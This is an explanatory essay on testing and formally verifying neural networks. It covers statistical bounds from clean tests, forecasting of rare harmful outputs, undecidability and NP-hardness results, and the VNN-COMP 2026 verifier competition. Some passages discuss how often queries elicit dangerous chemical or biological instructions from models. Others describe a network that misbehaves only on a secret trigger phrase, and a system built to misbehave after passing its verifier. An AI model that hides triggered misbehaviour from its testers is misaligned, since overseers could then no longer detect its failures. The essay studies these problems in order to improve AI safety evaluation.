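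Wolfram concludes that training finds a computation that "just happens to achieve the right results", and that people can't expect a general explanation of how a trained system works, only shortcuts in limited cases. His grids show that a blind search can succeed without finding anything a person would call a method, but they are far from showing that this is true of networks in general. The small network that adds numbers modulo 113 using angles is a counterexample to any claim that all trained networks work this way.

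Irreducibility also matters less for a single forward pass, because the pass has a fixed number of steps and a computer finishes it quickly. An engineer can run it to get the result. The lack of a shortcut matters more for long texts, which need a new pass for every token, and for questions about more inputs than anyone has time to run. For such questions, engineers can use verifiers, which try to prove things about every input in a set, or they can run a sample of the inputs and use statistics.

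### What clean tests allow

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 - p)^n. If p is larger than about 3/n, this probability is below 5%, because ln 0.05 is about -3. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people use the network 100 million times, the tests are compatible with up to 30,000 failures. The true number may well be 0, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in 100 million uses would take 300 million clean tests. The tests also have to be independent, so running one prompt 10,000 times at temperature 0 counts as a single test.

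The same bound applies to a program if people only test it and never read it. Suppose a programmer writes `True` instead of `a != b`, so the program is wrong whenever the two numbers are equal. If an engineer tests it with 10,000 random pairs of 64-bit integers, the chance that any pair contains two equal numbers is less than one in a thousand trillion. The tests will almost certainly all pass, but someone reading the code would notice the mistake immediately.

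The bound holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the tests, meaning that each kind of input is as common in use as it was in testing. In the example, the failure rate for random pairs is far below 3 in 10,000, but the bound can mislead because people often compare two equal numbers in real use.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test in which nothing went wrong can still contain information about how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Because the code usually draws tokens at random, a request for dangerous instructions might produce a refusal 9,999 times and the instructions once. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The method has four steps:

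1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set.
2. Convert each p into the score -log(-log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through these points, and extend it to see what the highest score would be among many more queries.

The straight line means that -log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries causes a failure once in about 9 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 once in about 3,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about -16 and -8, so -log p has halved. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries will cause a failure about once in 55 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 7. A developer who had tried each of the first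 1,000 queries only once would probably have seen no failures.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but whether it holds for language models has to be tested. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tried them on Claude models from 2024. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was wrong by an average of 2.4 powers of ten. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

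These errors are large by most standards, but a forecast that is too low by a factor of ten may still be useful to someone who would otherwise have assumed the risk was zero. The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate could lead a company to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because researchers can calculate it from the model's scores without sampling many replies. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

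Queries that each look safe can also carry a large risk together. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues could check their extrapolations only up to a thousand times as many queries, whereas companies handle billions of queries a day. They also drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when something fails, and Jones and colleagues left the effect of such shifts to later work.

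The method also works only if the test set includes near misses. The faulty program that returns `True` is always right for unequal numbers and always wrong for equal ones, so a test set without equal pairs contains nothing to extrapolate from. The same would probably be true of a network that misbehaved only when a particular password appeared in its context.

### Estimating rare outputs from the inside

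Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether using a network's weights, and not just its outputs, helps to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. They estimated how often a particular token would get the highest score. The networks were transformers with one, two or four layers, and the inputs followed simple patterns, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters.

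To check the estimates, the researchers first measured how often each token ranked first by running each network on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then picked tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of 0.

One approach was importance sampling, which draws unusual inputs more often than they naturally occur and then corrects for it. If a kind of input occurs once in a million times but the method draws it once in ten, each draw counts as 1/100,000 of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton used the network's internal calculations to find which input tokens raise the target's score, and drew those tokens more often. The method fails when it finds no input that produces the target, because the estimate is then 0.

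Their other approach, which doesn't need to find such an input, records the activations just before the network's final step and splits each set into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded sets give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would put the target on top. This assumes the two parts are independent, which may be false. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best overall.

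Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a weakness in that comparison. Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates before scoring them, partly to deal with the zeros, and used the true probabilities to choose the adjustment. In practice, those probabilities are unknown, which is why they have to be estimated.

Parulekar and Liu's method treats a rare event as a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before. The method moves through the space of activations, raising the target's score at each stage, and multiplies the estimated probabilities of the stages together. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the older recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer networks and roughly tied with it on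 the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method also relies on an assumption about how activations are distributed, so its estimates can be inaccurate if that assumption is wrong.

The Alignment Research Center has also tried to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs. If z follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives the exact average of ReLU(z) without sampling, as 1 divided by the square root of 2π, or about 0.399. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extend this idea to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). They start from a formula for the distribution of the inputs and approximate the distribution of the activations layer by layer. Their description of each layer includes the averages, how the units vary together,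 and further numbers called cumulants that measure departures from a bell curve.

For networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, the best versions of this calculation had an average squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computing. With two hidden layers, their error was about 1,000 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

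The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With the computing needed for about 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computing would almost always have found no such events. In this case, knowing the weights allowed a much better prediction than testing did.

However, the weights in these experiments were random numbers, and the inputs followed a bell curve. Training gives weights a structure that the calculation doesn't take into account, and no formula describes the distribution of what people type into a chatbot. In what they call a bold conjecture, Wu and colleagues propose that a calculation from the weights can match any other way of estimating a network's average behaviour, if one also knows how training produced those weights. If they are right, people could,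 for example, work out how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

Even a perfect method of this kind would give a probability of failure only for a stated distribution of inputs. If a network fails only when a prompt contains a particular odd phrase, the correct estimate for ordinary users' prompts might be one in a billion. If somebody then posted the phrase on a popular forum, more people would enter it and the estimate would be far too low.

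### Predicting success on a task

Most users just want to know whether a model will get their task right. Payroll software has a specification that covers every employee, so its users don't need to ask this about each one separately. For language models, people usually rely instead on the average score on a test, which gives little information about whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

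In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues try to predict a model's success on individual questions. They use 18 scales for what a question requires, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), GPT-4o follows a written guide to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each scale. A model's results on rated questions give a profile of its abilities on the same scales. A separate predictor then uses the ratings to estimate whether the model will succeed on an unseen question, including questions from new kinds of test.

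The scales describe what a task demands rather than its topic, so they should carry over to unfamiliar tasks better than an average score does. If a model usually fails questions that need level 4 quantitative reasoning, it is likely to fail a level 4 question about shipping too, even if all the earlier ones were about finance. Unlike an extrapolated failure rate, these predictions are also stated in terms people understand.

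But ratings of demand can predict a model's success only to the extent that it depends on what the question demands. Two models could each get half of all answers right. The first might get the same half of the questions right however they are worded, while the second gets every question right under only half of its wordings. Someone who knew how demanding each question was might predict the first model's results almost perfectly, but would predict the second's no better than chance.

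Romanou and colleagues measured where real models fall between these extremes. They split the variance in whether answers were right into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to different wordings of the same question. Wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. The true shares may be somewhat lower, because the researchers ran each version of a question only once and so counted any random variation between runs as an effect of wording. A typo hardly changes how much natural science or logic a question needs, so a rating of the question's demands is of little use for predicting whether the typo will change the answer.

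## How hard is it in principle to answer questions about every input?

Tests and statistics can show that a system rarely fails on inputs like the ones people tried, but only a proof can show that it works on every input in a given set. Two branches of theory describe the limits on automating such proofs. Computability theory concerns whether any method could always find the answer, and complexity theory concerns how long a method would take.

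### Programs that may never stop

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method does this correctly in every case. Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns the right answer for program p on input x. Somebody else could then write:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
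        while True: pass
    return 0
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program, uses `halts` to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is given its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns True and stops if `halts` returns False, so either answer is wrong. Therefore no `halts` function can always return the right answer. Running a program doesn't settle whether it stops, since one that is still going after a year might stop a minute later.

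Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost everything people want to know about a program's behaviour. It covers any property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, provided that some programs have it and others don't. No method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Computing exclusive-or is such a property. If a checker could always recognise it, one could find out whether any program P stops on x by giving the checker this function:

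```
def q(a, b):
    P(x)
    return a != b
```

If P stops on x, q computes exclusive-or, and if P runs forever, q never returns anything. Running the checker on q would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Both theorems concern methods that must work for every program, and neither rules out proving something about a particular one. For example, it is easy to prove that a loop that subtracts 1 from a positive whole number until it reaches 0 will stop. A checker that sometimes gives no verdict can still be useful if the verdicts it does give are always right. The theorems also don't show that the Collatz conjecture is unprovable.

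### A forward pass always ends

A feed-forward network performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so every forward pass ends. Melo, Máximo and colleagues point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that if the input is L bits long, an engineer could in principle check all 2^L possible inputs. A method also exists for ReLU networks whose inputs are real numbers, even though there are infinitely many of them. Bollig writes specifications for these networks in linear real arithmetic, a language of weighted sums and comparisons in which a procedure can determine whether each statement is true.

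Some questions are decidable for feed-forward networks but undecidable for programs in general, even though people usually think of the program as the analysable system and the network as the opaque one. Feed-forward networks have this advantage because they have no loops, which has nothing to do with weights. A symbolic program whose loops all run a fixed number of times also always ends, and questions about its behaviour on inputs of limited size are just as decidable.

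A network can also lose this advantage when ordinary code runs it repeatedly. A language model that generates tokens until it produces an end marker is not guaranteed to stop, so in practice the software cuts it off after a set number of tokens. An agent that calls the model until a task is finished also needs a limit on the number of calls, because the token limit applies only to each reply.

Real computers, however, have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, and a program that returns to an earlier state without new input will repeat itself forever. So in principle we can decide whether any program on a real machine halts. But a million bits (125 kilobytes) already allow 2^1,000,000 states, while Melo and colleagues put the practical limit at around 2^80. Many decidable questions therefore can't be answered in practice, and researchers in complexity theory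 try to identify which ones.

### From logic puzzles to ReLU networks

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes answer can always be confirmed in polynomial time with the right hint. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found one, and most researchers believe, without proof, that none exists. This belief is written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

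A standard NP-complete problem is 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three variables, some possibly negated. For example:

(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

The hint would be a choice of values that works, such as setting a to true and the others to false. With three variables, one can try all eight choices, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10^90, too many to try.

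The matching question for networks, called reachability, is whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. If the output limits describe dangerous outputs, a "no" answer is a proof of safety. The following ReLU network turns the two-clause puzzle into a reachability question.

```
va = ReLU(1/2 - a) + ReLU(a - 1/2) - 1/2
vb = ReLU(1/2 - b) + ReLU(b - 1/2) - 1/2
vc = ReLU(1/2 - c) + ReLU(c - 1/2) - 1/2
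k1 = 1 - ReLU(1 - a - b - c)
k2 = 1 - ReLU(1 - (1 - a) - (1 - b) - c)
y  = k1 + k2
```

The value va equals -a when a is below 1/2 and a - 1 otherwise, so it is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. When the inputs are bits, k1 is 1 if the first clause is true and 0 if it is false, and k2 works the same way for the second clause. The expression 1 - a stands for "not a".

| a | b | c | va, vb, vc | k1 | k2 | y |
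|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | all 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | all 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | all 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | all -1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes va, vb and vc all 0 and y equal to 2. One can build such a network for any 3SAT formula, and its size grows in proportion to the formula's. A method that quickly answered every reachability question would also quickly solve every 3SAT problem, and therefore every problem in NP.

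The last row shows why the network has to check that every input is 0 or 1. If every input is 1/2, the three terms in any clause add up to 3/2, which is more than 1, so the clause comes out as 1. Without the check, even a self-contradictory formula would seem to have a solution.

An influential proof from 2017 by Katz and colleagues went wrong at this point, as Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, explain. It tested each input with ReLU(ε - x) + ReLU(x + ε - 1), where ε is a small number, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Only values of x near 0 or 1 were supposed to pass. In fact every x from 0 to 1 passes: if ε is 0.1 and x is 0.5, the result is 0. Sälzer and Lange replaced this with the test used above. (Katz and colleagues also repaired it, in a different way.)

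The same proof had a gap in its argument that reachability belongs to NP. It used the input itself as the hint, but an input is a list of real numbers, and the proof didn't show that these are short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLU units are on. Given that list, only weighted sums and limits on them remain, and linear programming can solve these in polynomial time. Reachability is therefore in NP, as the older proof concluded. The new argument also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If that number is bounded, reachability can be decided in polynomial time, however many other units the network has.

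One might hope that simple networks are easier. Sälzer and Lange show that a single hidden layer and one output are already enough for NP-hardness, meaning that the problem is at least as hard as any in NP. For the two-clause puzzle, their construction gives a network with eight ReLU units:

```
y = ReLU(1/2 - a) + ReLU(a - 1/2)
  + ReLU(1/2 - b) + ReLU(b - 1/2)
  + ReLU(1/2 - c) + ReLU(c - 1/2)
  - ReLU(1 - a - b - c)
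  - ReLU(a + b - c - 1)
```

If each input lies between 0 and 1, each of the first three lines contributes at most 1/2, and reaches 1/2 only when its input is 0 or 1. The last two lines subtract a positive amount for each false clause. So y reaches 3/2 exactly when the inputs are a solution. The problem stays hard even if every weight and bias is either 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, though the networks then need more layers.

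NP-hardness is a statement about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no method is fast for all networks, but a method may still be fast for most of the networks that people want to check. It isn't a special defect of networks either. The original puzzle is also a program:

```
return (a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)
```

Deciding whether a program of this form ever returns True is the same NP-complete problem, even though the program has no loops and every variable has a name. But programmers usually have a reason to think each line will do its job, and a proof can often follow their reasoning. Someone who has only a trained network's weights has to search for a reason, and there may not be a short one.

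### Transformers and texts of any length

A transformer's forward pass also ends, whatever text it receives. But if texts can be any length, there are infinitely many of them, and questions about all of them can be undecidable even though each pass is quick. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which are transformers that take in a whole text and return a verdict, as a spam filter might. It asks whether there is a method that can decide, for every encoder, if some text makes it return 1.

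For one idealised class of transformer encoders, no method can decide in every case whether some input makes the encoder return 1. These encoders calculate with exact numbers of any size, receive detailed numerical information about each token's position, and use "hardmax" attention, in which each position takes information only from the positions that score highest. The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The rules state which tiles may be next to each other, which tile comes first and which comes last. The player has to lay one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on, until a row ends with the last tile. No method can decide for every set of rules whether this is possible. Sälzer and colleagues show how to build an encoder that takes a list of tiles as its text, finds each tile's neighbours by attention, and returns 1 exactly when the list follows all the rules. A method that could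 decide whether any input makes such an encoder return 1 would therefore also decide whether the puzzle can be solved. Checking one list is easy, but even if every list up to a certain length fails, a longer one might work.

The question remains undecidable if the precision is limited but grows with the logarithm of the text's length. It becomes decidable under either of two restrictions that real systems satisfy:

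- **A maximum length.** There are then finitely many texts to try. With a limit of n tokens the problem is in NP if its size counts n in full, and it is NP-complete for classes that include the idealised encoders.
- **A fixed number of bits for every value.** Such an encoder can distinguish only so many situations, and in a long enough text some passages make no difference. If it accepts any text at all, it therefore accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, so a search can stop there.

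Even under the second restriction, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder can use any scheme for marking positions, so no polynomial-time method exists, whether or not P = NP. The undecidability proofs depend on hardmax, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether they carry over to the softmax attention that real models use. Such questions are decidable in principle for a deployed language model, because it has fixed precision and limited context, and the obstacle is the amount of computation needed.

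### Questions that are easier for decision trees

Complexity theory can also compare kinds of model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, treat one kind of model as more interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions take less computation to answer. Suppose a system accepts or rejects loan applications that consist of yes-or-no answers. A rejected applicant might ask for the smallest number of answers that would have to change for her to be accepted, or for a sufficient reason, which is a set of her answers that guarantees rejection whatever the others are.

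The table gives their results for decision trees, linear models (which compare one weighted sum with a threshold) and ReLU networks. "Fast" means polynomial time.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k answers alter the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of answers a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
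| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k answers? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the blanks lead to acceptance? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as an NP-complete one, but a short hint confirms the answer "no" instead of "yes". Researchers believe the classes Σ₂ᵖ and #P are harder still.

The first question is fast to answer for a tree because an algorithm can go through the leaves labeled "accept", count how many of the applicant's answers conflict with the tests on the path to each one, and take the smallest count. A network has no list of leaves to go through. However, "fast" is relative to the size of the model, so rewriting a network as a tree may not make the question practical to answer, since the tree can be too large to store.

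Finding a tree's shortest sufficient reasons is NP-complete, and counting is no easier for linear models than for networks. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition captures what people mean by interpretability. A tree with a million leaves could do well by their measure even if no one could understand it as a whole.

All four questions concern one decision at a time. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, add questions about a model's decisions as a whole, and find that these aren't always harder. Consider a system that computes `a or b`. When both inputs are true, either one alone is a sufficient reason for the output. Larger systems can have an enormous number of such alternatives, which is why finding the shortest is hard. A globally sufficient set has to determine the output for every combination of input values, so here it must contain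 both `a` and `b`. There is only one smallest global set, and it consists of the inputs that can ever change the output.

For decision trees, finding the smallest global set is fast, while finding the smallest local one is NP-complete. To check whether a loan tree ever depends on gender, one can compare every "accept" leaf with every "reject" leaf and look for a pair that the same applicant could reach by changing only the answer about gender. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global version is also easier than the local one for networks. But networks have no leaves to compare, and the global version still amounts to searching for two inputs that differ only in gender and get different decisions. For linear models, by contrast, the local version is fast and the global one is coNP-complete.

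Researchers who look inside networks face a similar search, since they often try to find a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. A network with n units has 2^n possible parts, and checking even one can be hard if it has to match the whole network on every input. In the two-clause network, add a final unit, ReLU(y - 1), which is 1 when both clauses are true and 0 when either is false. Deleting this unit makes the output always 0, which matches the original network on every input of bits exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast way to check whether a circuit matches the network on every input would therefore solve 3SAT quickly. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the computational complexity of circuit discovery, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites their paper in its work on finding circuits with provable guarantees. Checking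 that a circuit matches the network on a chosen sample of inputs is much easier, but the match may fail on other inputs.

### Is alignment undecidable?

Melo and colleagues apply these theorems to AI safety. They assume that we already have a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. They argue that, even so, no method can decide whether all the outputs of an arbitrary AI system would pass. Their informal proof resembles the one about `contrary`. If a verifier worked for all systems, somebody could build a system that runs the verifier on its own code and misbehaves if the code passes.

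The argument is sound for arbitrary programs, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't apply to a feed-forward network when the verifier needs more steps than the network has, because the network would have to finish running the verifier within one forward pass. Melo and colleagues accept that the question is decidable for systems that are guaranteed to stop, given inputs of fixed size. The argument does apply to an agent that can write and run programs with unlimited time and memory. Nobody has a way to judge whether behavior fits human values, which is a serious difficulty even when the question is decidable.

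They propose building systems from a few parts with a proven property, combined only in ways that preserve it, instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems. In their example, one layer always halts because it takes a fixed amount of computation, and so does any finite stack of layers. But many properties of interest don't carry over so easily. A component that raises a drug dose by at most 10% may be harmless, while ten of them in a row can raise it by 159%.

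They also suggest running the judge on every output and substituting a harmless default whenever it rejects one. This guarantees that every output passes the judge, whatever the weights are, as long as the model and the judge both stop. However, the judge may pass harmful outputs, and if it checks each output separately, it could pass every step of a harmful plan.

In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, the independent researcher Agarwal (2026) argues more broadly that no verification method can be sound (never certify a misaligned system), be complete (never reject an aligned one) and run in polynomial time all at once. One half of her argument, which combines the NP-hardness of ReLU verification with Rice's theorem, is a fair summary of known results. She acknowledges that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, because their context and precision are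 fixed.

The other half is much weaker. It relies on the fact that two systems can agree on every input a verifier tries but differ on others. Agarwal's example is a system that returns 1 when x is greater than a threshold and counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only for x between those numbers, so a verifier that tries no input in that range can't tell them apart. But a verifier that reads the parameters can compare the threshold with 0.05. The argument limits black-box testing, though Agarwal presents it as a limit on all fast verification, even if P = NP.

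In her own experiment, she trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region, then checked it with bound propagation, which calculates limits on a network's values layer by layer. This proved the property for all of the infinitely many points in a smaller square covering 49% of the region, but failed for squares covering 64% or more. The failure means that the bounds were too loose, or possibly that the network's output fell below 0.5 somewhere. It doesn't show that every fast method would fail.

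### Restricting how a system is built

A common argument in AI safety takes Melo and colleagues' remedy further. It holds that people make a complicated artefact secure by restricting how they build it, rather than by trying to secure whatever an unrestricted process produces. A programmer who uses a suitable language and simple patterns can often prove that a program is safe, while proving even modest things about a stranger's compiled program can be very hard.

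The Collatz conjecture is the usual example, because an unrestricted process for generating programs could easily produce something similar by accident. No one would then know how to prove that the resulting program always stops. A more restricted method of construction can rule out such problems, for example by allowing only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, but this makes some useful programs harder or impossible to write.

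This is a strong argument against expecting to prove things about any network that training happens to produce, but a weaker one for preferring symbolic programs to neural networks. The Collatz program is symbolic, and a network's layered structure is also a restriction, one that guarantees halting. Engineers can add other restrictions. If all the weights that multiply a ReLU network's inputs and activations are 0 or more, raising an input can never lower an output, because every step preserves the order. A bank could use this to guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, whatever the network's size and without checking any inputs.

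But such a network can't compute exclusive-or, because when one input is 1, raising the other from 0 to 1 has to lower the output from 1 to 0. This is why the network for exclusive-or needs its weight of -2.

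## What has been proved about real networks and real software?

Engineers can build a network so that some proofs about it are easy, but most networks come from ordinary training. To prove something about one of these, people use a program called a verifier. Verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks, but verifiers have still settled thousands of questions about trained networks, including a few with over 100 million weights.

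### One property, step by step

Here is the exclusive-or network again:

```
s  = a + b
h1 = ReLU(s)
h2 = ReLU(s - 1)
y  = h1 - 2*h2
```

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when a and b are both between 0 and 1. A person can work this out from the weights, but a verifier needs a routine that also works on networks nobody understands.

Verifiers usually start by looking for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. They pick an input and repeatedly move it a little in the direction that raises y, without leaving the allowed range. From (0.2, 0.3), where y is 0.5, this leads to a point where a + b and y are both 1, and any further step lowers y. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, this point would be a counterexample. When the search finds no counterexample, one may still exist, so verifiers next calculate limits on y.

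The simplest way is to calculate an interval for each value in turn. The sum s lies between 0 and 2, so h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1. So y must lie between 0 - 2 = -2 and 2 - 0 = 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the property. The upper limit combines h1 = 2 with h2 = 0, which can't happen, because h1 is 2 only when s is 2, and h2 is then 1.

A method called CROWN avoids this by keeping the limits as formulas, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Since s is never negative, h1 is just s. The total for h2 is z = s - 1, which can have either sign. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is at most u(z - l)/(u - l), the straight line that joins its two end points. It is also at least λz for any slope λ from 0 to 1. Here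 l is -1 and u is 1, so

λ(s - 1) ≤ h2 ≤ s/2

The verifier substitutes these formulas into y = s - 2·h2. The upper limit on h2 gives y ≥ s - s = 0. The lower limit, with λ = 1/2, gives y ≤ s - (s - 1) = 1. So y lies between 0 and 1, which proves the property. These limits on y are exact, because the network reaches both 0 and 1.

The upper limit on y depends on λ. It is s when λ = 0 and 2 - s when λ = 1, and either can be as large as 2. In general, its maximum is the larger of 2λ and 2 - 2λ, which is smallest at λ = 1/2. A larger network has many such slopes, and a method called α-CROWN adjusts them all by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct limit, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time without risking a false proof.

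If the limits are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, which is called branch and bound. In the example it can split on the sign of s - 1:

- If s is at most 1, h2 is 0 and y = s, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If s is at least 1, h2 is s - 1 and y = 2 - s, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds over the whole range. The verifier needed no slope here because h2 is exactly linear in each case. In a large network, it may have to split each case repeatedly, and every further split can double the number of cases.

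Without splitting, these methods are sound but incomplete, meaning that they never prove a false property but sometimes give no answer. Branch and bound makes them complete for ReLU networks, since it settles every question if it has enough time. (This assumes exact arithmetic.)

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the 2026 results. The main track had 13 tools and 3,373 questions about 467 networks, grouped into 24 benchmarks. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit, often less than two minutes.

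The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines all the steps above and handles thousands of cases at once on a graphics chip. It settled 3,164 of the questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
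| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs, transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the transformers, but α,β-CROWN settled every question about it and left 77 of the 200 about the transformers open. This is partly because some of the VGG16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them much easier, and partly because straight lines fit the curved functions in attention layers badly.

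The 94% does not measure how often verification works in general, because people chose the questions to be informative. The transformer benchmark excludes every image that a basic version of CROWN could already verify and every image with a counterexample that a standard search could find. Its designers also made the transformers smaller and replaced one kind of layer to make verification easier.

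Some questions that used to be very hard are now routine. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision, a single property could take days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Another benchmark takes 100 random 3SAT puzzles, each with up to 100 variables, and encodes them as ReLU networks much like the two-clause network in the previous section. Four tools solved all of them, although this kind of problem is hard in the worst case.

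The tool in second place, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model.

### Which answers to trust

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A claim of proof is harder to check, and the competition doesn't require tools to supply the proof. The organisers accept the claim unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

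The organisers recorded 1,135 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, produced 955 of them, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT produced 94 of the remaining 180, an older tool called nnenum produced 58, and α,β-CROWN produced one.

The scoring can also give credit for unchecked claims. On the transformer benchmark, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got full marks because no other tool had a counterexample. Its claims may all be true, but the competition gives little reason to believe the extra 77, especially as ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. The competition also counted 204 of SobolBox's claims of proof as correct, although SobolBox estimates the limits from samples and its developer describes such claims as unsound.

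One benchmark tests how well counterexamples catch false claims of proof. Some of its networks have deliberately hidden counterexamples that a standard search would probably miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and Vibecheck found 39, but no other tool found more than 14. If the strongest tools didn't take part, a false claim could easily go unrefuted.

Verifiers could instead output a certificate that a simpler program can check. For the exclusive-or network, the certificate could consist of the split on s - 1 and the formula for y in each half. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such certificates a long-term goal. The competition's organisers had said the same a year earlier, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

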